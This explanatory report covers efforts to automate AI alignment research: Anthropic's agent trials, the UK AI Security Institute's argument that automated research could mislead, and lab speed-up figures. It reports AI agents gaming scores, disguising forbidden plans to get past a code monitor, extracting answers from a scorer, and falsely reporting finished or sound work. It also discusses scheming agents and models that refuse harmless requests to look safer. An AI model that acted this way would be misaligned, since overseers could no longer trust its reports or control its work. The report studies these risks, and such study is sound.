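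Without correct answers, it is hard to tell whether weak-to-strong supervision has worked. Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct answers both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. The researchers had these for chat, maths and code, and hid them from the agents, but nobody has correct answers about which alignment projects will succeed. EleutherAI makes the same point about weak-to-strong supervision in general, arguing that even when a model generalises as its developers hoped, they need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it. If the method that backfired on code also failed at a task like judging alignment projects, the failure would be hard to detect because there would be no score to show it.

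Developers could use the same setup for capabilities research by giving the agents a score for coding ability instead. Clark reads the results as very early and tentative evidence that AI research in general can be automated. Solving the alignment problem would also have commercial uses, since a method that gets strong performance from a model despite poor labels would help any developer who finds good labels expensive.

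Capabilities research may gain more from such agents than alignment research does, since capabilities results are usually easier to score. The trial did not test this, because Anthropic did not also give the agents a capabilities problem. The trial is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up one kind of alignment work, but it does not show how that speed-up compares with the one in capabilities research.

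## Claude agents on ten alignment failures, August 2026

The April trial covered a single problem that was unusually easy to score. Anthropic's next trial, published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten problems closer to a developer's everyday safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that would, for example, make a model more honest or harder to trick into helping with a crime. They also paid 28 human safety researchers to propose methods for most of the same problems.

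Researchers had already built benchmarks, or standard tests, for all ten failures. The slow part of the research was the cycle of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix worked elsewhere without damaging the model. The trial tested whether agents could take over that cycle.

### The research loop

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Their target was a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Chen and colleagues describe a loop with six steps:

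1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing each method they find.
2. Each research agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web and picks a method to try.
3. The agent writes a short paper on how the method works and why it should help. The system freezes the paper before training starts, so the agent cannot rewrite its reasoning to fit the result.
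4. One monitor, also a Claude model, reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or training data written by Claude or another larger model. A second monitor rejects code that differs from the paper.
5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result to a forum and leaderboard, along with code that the other agents can reuse.

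The agent then starts again in a new session, with only a memory file of what it has tried. A run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores level off.

The rule against using Claude's own writing matters for the larger plan. An agent could probably improve a small model a lot by training it to imitate Claude, but this method would not help align the most capable model, which has no better model to imitate.

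In April, agents had extracted correct answers from the scorer. The design also prevented this, because agents submitted a trained model and never saw a test question.

### Closed fractions and the geometric mean

Chen and colleagues score each benchmark by its closed fraction, which works like the performance gap recovered in the April trial:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agent trains it, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1.

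Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the fractions' product. An agent therefore gains most by improving the benchmark where it has made the least progress. Suppose a model starts at 50 per cent on all three benchmarks, and training lifts two to 90 per cent, closing 0.8 of each gap, but leaves the third unchanged. The ordinary average of the closed fractions is 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0. If the third benchmark rises to 55 per cent, a closed fraction of 0.1, the geometric mean rises to 0.4.

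This severity is needed because a method can do very well on one test of a failure without fixing the failure. Chen and colleagues checked this by having three teams work on jailbreaks, each targeting only one benchmark, different from the others'. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks it had not seen.

### How much the agents improved the models

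The agents found a method that helped with every failure, although the share of the gap it closed varied widely.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
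| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
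| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% |

These scores come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. As a harder test, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark per failure and never mentioned it to the agents. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

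A held-out benchmark can still be too easy to pass. In another single-benchmark experiment, on prompt injection, a team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on its target benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues concluded that the method was specific to one test. Yet a chart in the first version of their report shows the method closing 69 per cent of the gap on the held-out benchmark, so anyone who looked only at that benchmark would have thought the method worked generally.

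The methods still produced held-out gains when Chen and colleagues repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still much smaller than commercial systems.

### Audits in conversation

The test with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, was the cleanest because nobody had used its results to choose among the methods. A Claude model invents a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. Claude then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

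Chen and colleagues give detailed figures for two failures. On prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, where 1 is perfect, so the benchmark gains carried over well. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28 per cent of the way to 1, although the same method had closed 82 per cent of the benchmark gap. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. The agents' later progress on the benchmarks may therefore have done little for the model's honesty in open conversation, though four audited methods per failure are too few to be sure.

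The mismatch between benchmark and audit results was starker for sycophancy. In one extra run, a monitor accepted only ideas it judged surprising. This run closed 34 per cent of the benchmark gap, compared with 23 per cent for an ordinary run of similar length, but its winning method did worse in the audit.

### The cost to other abilities

Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the data do not support that. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and rejected a method only if the drop was too large to be noise. Because the tests were small, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to lead to rejection.

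Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward hacking method, the most successful in the table, also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues checked for this in a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, in which twelve agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but they rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Without the refusal check, an automated researcher would have reported more than twice the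 progress and delivered a less useful model.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to design a training method. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each one and trained the target model with it three times.

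The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67 per cent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10 per cent.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people submitted designs without ever seeing results, while the agents could run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again. This mattered especially for the capability check. An agent whose method failed the check could adjust it half an hour later. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and improved the safety score. Excluding those three, the agents' average time to take the lead rises to 8.6 hours.

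The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best one would still appear about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size could not explain the result on jailbreaks, but it is more than half of the 14-point lead on sycophancy.

On deception, Anthropic's announcement compares 85 per cent for the agents with 20 per cent for the humans. The first figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the second is the average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method is about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference.

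Those two methods were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer when someone pushed it to lie as it gave without pressure. The human method focused on prompts where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. At least here, the person had found the central idea, and the agents' advantage came from refining it.

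The cost difference is easier to defend. Each agent used about $4 of Claude's time per hour, while the human researchers earned $150 per hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for a human to spend eight hours on one idea. But the $4 excludes the GPUs and the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks, which people did by hand.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find. The trial supports the first two steps. Nobody tested whether people could improve the agents' methods, or how well the researchers would have done with the same GPUs and two days to experiment.

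### Starting from human ideas

In 30 new runs, Chen and colleagues told the agents to start by faithfully implementing a particular human idea, then improve it or move on if something else worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Giving each agent on a team a different human idea did not help either. On jailbreaks, such teams began with a wider range of approaches, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts as the agents settled on the same few techniques. In an April comparison of only two teams, the one with varied starting points had done much better.

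The August result is stronger evidence that current agents do not need a person to choose their first idea, at least on well-studied problems. It does not show that they can do without human research, because all the agents read the same survey of published work and 98 per cent of their sycophancy methods built on one published technique. Without internet access, agents closed 29 per cent of the sycophancy gap when they had the survey and 21 per cent when they did not. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the survey matters this much, agents may need more guidance on problems with little literature.

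### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, Claude models read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. The technology news site The New Stack put the rate in its headline, which Four Signals reproduces in *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026).

Most of the cases were mild. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

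The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4 per cent includes only what the monitors detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People would struggle to do this checking themselves. The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact ran automated alignment projects, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each project produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. The short papers in Anthropic's trial should be easier to follow, but there were about 1,600 of them, and the methods grew more complicated as each run went on.

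### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In all of these experiments, a strong model improved weaker ones, but the plan to automate alignment research eventually requires weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve, taken from before most of its alignment training.

Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had around 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 per cent.

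Anthropic describes the small dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's efficiency, because the normal procedure has to align the model in general, while Sonnet 5 had only ten failures to fix. The agent was also working directly to improve the audit score on which it reached 65 per cent. And Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the early Opus, scoring 156 to its 158 on an index of general capability. Still, the result is more practical than that of the April trial.

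### Limits and a change of title

Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. They also did not test whether the gains last. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models other skills, such as coding, and doing a lot of it after the alignment training might undo the gains.

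A later version of the report is worded more carefully. Chen and colleagues changed the title from "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" to "Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures". In the abstract, they now write that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, and they call the human proposals "one-shot". They also dropped a line saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The main results stayed the same, and an appendix to the first version had already disclosed the fall in instruction-following, so the changes mostly make the headline claims match the evidence.

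The restriction to well-characterized failures matters because some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and without one the agents have no measure of progress. The trial also provides little evidence about tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge, which Bowkis and colleagues consider the most dangerous to automate.

Even measurable failures may take much longer to study than these ten. The agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each needed only half an hour of training, followed by quick tests. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities.

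## The UK AI Security Institute's case that automated alignment could mislead

In both Claude trials, researchers could check the agents' work against a score, but much of alignment research has no score. In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, argued that automating alignment research could leave people confidently wrong. They said that even agents that don't sabotage the research or want to deceive anyone could produce a large and persuasive body of work concluding that the next AI system is safe when it is not.

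The paper sets aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents might pursue a hidden objective (scheming) and sabotage the research, or people and agents together might find no way to align the next system. In the second case, the developer would at least know it had failed and could hold back. A developer misled by its own research would see no reason to hold back. In Carlsmith's terms, it would overestimate its safety range.

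### How each generation would vouch for the next

Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a series of agents, starting with Agent 0. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming. Many copies of it then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and collect evidence about it. They use this evidence to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

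The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. In any form it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the systems rated 99 per cent likely to be safe should be safe. Nobody could confirm this by counting, because there would be few generations and one bad case could be a catastrophe.

If Agent 1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2. A mistake in assessing one agent can therefore carry over into the assessment of the next. For example, if each of ten handovers had an independent 5 per cent chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

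At first, people would choose the targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents would invent the research programmes and write the assessments, and people would act more like a funder reading reports from the scientists it pays. But agents make judgement calls from the start, even in work that looks routine. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did.

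### Tasks that people cannot reliably judge

Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though people may still judge answers well. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, but it is hard to specify exactly what makes the picture show a bus.

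Human judgement is also systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. People err in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't average out the errors. Deciding which scientific ideas to believe is often such a task. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium they thought light travelled through, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it.

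Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not be able to, since the decisive test of whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to deploy it. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. They also have to combine many uncertain results and decide which research directions deserve more effort. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) similarly argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, so the bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter.

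Capabilities research has fuzzy tasks too, but it has better feedback. Griffin (2026), an AISI colleague, points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that a bad research idea eventually leads to a disappointing benchmark score. Griffin compares choosing feedback to choosing how to test a drug. Testing it on patients is informative but dangerous, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Capabilities researchers can get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe, but alignment researchers may not be able to.

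This is one of the better reasons to expect AI to speed up safety research less than capabilities research. It applies mainly to future systems, though, because developers can observe and correct much of what today's models do wrong. They lose that feedback only for failures that first appear in a system too powerful to correct.

### Why the errors would be harder to find

People make mistakes in alignment research too, so the argument depends on agents' mistakes being harder to catch. One reason to expect this is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a batch of research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might cut those 80 to 8 and leave the other 20 unchanged. The work would then contain 28 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would miss 20 of the 28. They would also see a tenfold drop in errors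 and might reasonably start to trust the work.

Current models already show some of this tendency. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and, in 29 per cent of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

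Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent could save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", where the model under test can read the name, and a reviewer might not think to check for that. Other leaks would be subtler. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from faint clues in the style, so the wording of a test could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

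Reviewers will miss even more if they have to rush through as many papers as the agents wrote in Anthropic's August trial. In both Claude trials, people designed the measures of success. If agents also begin to design these measures, a flaw in one will affect every project that optimises for it.

Finally, a way to align superintelligence might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then be unable to follow the argument well enough to find its errors. This worry is more speculative than the others and matters most once the agents are well beyond human ability.

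### Correlated evidence

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how models behave, that error undermines all of them.

Suppose that five tests each miss a dangerous flaw 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

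0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose that half of each test's misses have one shared cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. This cause is present 10 per cent of the time, and then every test misses the flaw. The rest of the time, each test misses it with probability 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20 per cent. The probability that all five miss it is now

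0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002,

or about 10 per cent, more than 300 times higher. Nobody could discover this by examining the tests one at a time, because each is exactly as reliable as before. More tests of the same kind barely help either. With ten independent tests, the chance that all miss the flaw falls to about one in ten million, but with the shared cause it stays at 10 per cent.

Suppose that a sound system always passes and that the developer initially thinks a flaw is as likely as not. After five passes, the probability of a flaw is about 0.03 per cent if the tests are independent and about 9 per cent if they share the cause. A developer might reasonably release the system in the first case but hold it back in the second.

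Human research also has correlated errors, but copies of one model share weights and training data, so they probably share more blind spots than human researchers do. Some dependencies are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, the arguments of every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

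A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' online summary compares this to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how risks moved together, so their models looked sound until prices fell. Better statistics would probably not have saved them, because nobody had questioned the framing behind the evidence they were combining.

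A developer could avoid some of the problem by relying on a few decisive studies. But someone has to choose those studies, and if an agent chooses them, the assessment again depends on the agent's judgement.

### What inspections of research runs have found

The AISI paper is mostly about agents that do not exist yet. Several teams have inspected current research agents' work, mainly in fields other than alignment, and found that serious errors are common.

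Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight AI systems on 100 tasks based on published science and kept all the logs, code and drafts. They then used an AI judge, which they had checked against experts' labels on 50 runs, to search the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 82.5 per cent of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw when reviewing its own work but still reported the same conclusion. In 72.1 per cent, the code did not do what the report described. The second figure is more reliable, because experts found it harder to agree on failures of self-review than on mismatches they could see in the files.

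Stronger models may not solve this. Fei and colleagues found that the strongest ones invented evidence much less often, but that all eight systems made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate.

Invented results are also a smaller part of the problem than they might seem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written on open scientific problems. Only 21 had passed an AI judge's integrity check. They had people label 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real, but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87 to 95 per cent of these.

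The judges were unreliable too. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI model regrade 30 papers using the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the original judge. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated AI-written papers and marked down statements that flagged risks, a bias that would be especially harmful in reviews of safety research.

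*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the inspection closest to the work that the plan would automate. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

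AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same problems during the project. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and kept the flawed design. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. However, a repeat of one project with a different model and software had a similar outcome.

These studies confirm that agents often write up bad research as if it were good. They don't show that the errors are hard to find, because inspectors can count only the errors they recognise. Many of the errors they found would be easy to fix. A program could compare each number with the run it came from, or reject a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it wrote down.

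The poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found is more worrying. No simple check would have caught it, and the people who did catch it had already spent months answering the same questions. Reviewers of new alignment research will not have that advantage.

### Two possible remedies

Training agents on people's ratings of hard-to-supervise work would teach them to win approval, which is the original problem. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives.

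One is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on a related task that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. As with weak-to-strong supervision, developers can't measure whether the skill has carried over without a way to judge the harder task.

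Some people expect that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will be enough, since models have already become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers could use human feedback to train models to write. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how they will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

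The other remedy is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided, usually by breaking it into easier pieces. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer until a person can settle it by judging a single point. But some of the pieces will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Breaking up the problem helps only if such questions are easier than the original one, and nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

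The judgments about each piece also have to be combined. Debate was designed for chains of deduction, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in unknown ways. In the example of the five tests, a person could judge every test correctly and still arrive at 0.00032 instead of 0.1 by treating the tests as independent.

Researchers can study both remedies now on problems with known answers. They could use tasks that an expert can grade but a novice can't, and measure how much a method helps the novice grade them. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

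### Replies from those who expect automation to work

*Alignment is not solved*, which Leike wrote a few months before the AISI paper, argues that developers could work around agents' poor judgement. Leike suggests letting agents try many ideas, including bad ones, then filtering the results. Agents could repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Where there is no natural score, researchers could write a marking scheme and revise it until it is hard to game. Leike adds that decisions about research taste take very little of the team's time, so automating everything else would still help a great deal.

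These are sensible ways to get more out of agents, but they do not deal with shared errors. Repeating an experiment removes errors due to chance, but if the same model repeats it under the same assumptions, the 10 per cent in the example does not fall. The time a decision takes also does not show how much depends on it.

In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. A new employee's work may also look good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Shah considers this risk more severe with AI but likewise sees it as something to reduce. Employees also mislead and flatter their managers, and Shah thinks the imperfect ways organisations cope with this could work much better on AI. One reply was that organisations often drift from their original purpose, and that ten thousand copies of one employee, each thinking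 fifty times as fast as a person, could make this much worse.

A commenter on the AISI summary raises another objection: people will not be so easily convinced. They will know that some AI research is bad without knowing which parts, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity.

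Giving AI-produced safety research less weight would be safer than false confidence, but it could still defeat the plan to automate alignment research. Suppose AI multiplies the output of safety research by ten, but people can give each result only a fifth of the usual weight. Safety research then effectively doubles in speed. If AI also makes capabilities research five times as fast, safety researchers finish 200 units of useful work before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, compared with 500 if AI had sped up neither kind of research.

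A commenter who works on testing physical AI systems thinks that Bowkis and colleagues define the hard category too broadly. Engineers in that field measure how many of the relevant situations they have tested and keep looking for kinds they have missed, so they can check part of what was a vague judgement about safety. The commenter concedes that this would not help with correlated evidence. It also would not help with a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

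It is also not obvious why AI that is bad at alignment research would be good at capabilities research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay that builds on an earlier argument by Wentworth, describes the risk of AI that is more convincing than correct. A commenter objected that such an AI doesn't work very well, so its ideas for improving itself should fail too. The author replied that developers can quickly test whether an improvement works in the short term and discard the failures, so they would keep the ideas that work at first and cause trouble later.

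The essay concludes that safety researchers should help make AI more truthful and better at knowing what it does not know, even though this is partly capabilities research. Critics replied that such work doesn't help if it advances dangerous capabilities as much as it advances safety. But better judgement may help safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can already check more of their results against benchmarks.

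## Research speed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic's two trials gave agents problems that suited AI. In a company's everyday research, AI speeds up some tasks enormously and others hardly at all, so the overall gain is harder to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on AI's contribution to their everyday research in 2026. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent runtime, so they are only indirect evidence of m_c and m_s, the factors by which AI speeds up capabilities and safety research.

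### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

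In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

The question sensibly covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so counting those years as time saved would exaggerate the gain.

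Writing code is also only part of research. To test whether Claude could choose what to do next, Anthropic selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64 per cent of the time, and that of Opus 4.5, the best Claude model the previous November, 51 per cent of the time.

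These were all moments when the researcher had room to do better. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models had the better idea only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher has room to do better at one moment in five and makes a strong move at the rest. Mythos Preview would then have the better idea about 29 per cent of the time, which makes it a useful second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

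In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew up the list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The increase is strikingly fast even if the grading is rough. But Claude leading a task doesn't imply any particular speedup, so the index can't substitute for m_c.

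### OpenAI's figures

In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that for every eight hours a person works, agents run for a combined 24.8 hours, including agents started by other agents. An hour an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much towards this total as an hour in which it solves the problem.

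Other measures of AI use have grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, though research presumably sped up by less than that. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

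OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks successfully, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July on both short and long tasks. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced.

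Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is a smaller piece of evidence that research sped up, but perhaps the most convincing, because no longer having to wait for help saves a researcher time, while running three more agents may not.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Because success varied so much between tasks, an average success rate is a poor guide to how well agents do a particular kind of research, including safety research.

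### Self-estimates and measured speed-ups

Anthropic's fourfold figure is a self-estimate, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it.

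The tools have improved a great deal since then. In February, METR (2026) published estimates from a later trial. Developers who returned from the original study took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Taking 18 per cent less time means working 1.2 times as fast, and taking 38 per cent less means working 1.6 times as fast. To work four times as fast, a developer would have to take 75 per cent less time.

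METR thinks this trial probably underestimated the speed-up. The main reason, as quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, is that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those are presumably the developers AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once. As AI tools improve, refusals and the use of several agents make such trials harder to run.

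METR (2026) then published a survey in May, in which respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that are quick but not worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

These findings suggest discounting the estimate of four and relying more on evidence other than people's impressions. They do not refute the estimate, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the developers in either trial and work at a company built around using it.

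### From eight times the code to faster research

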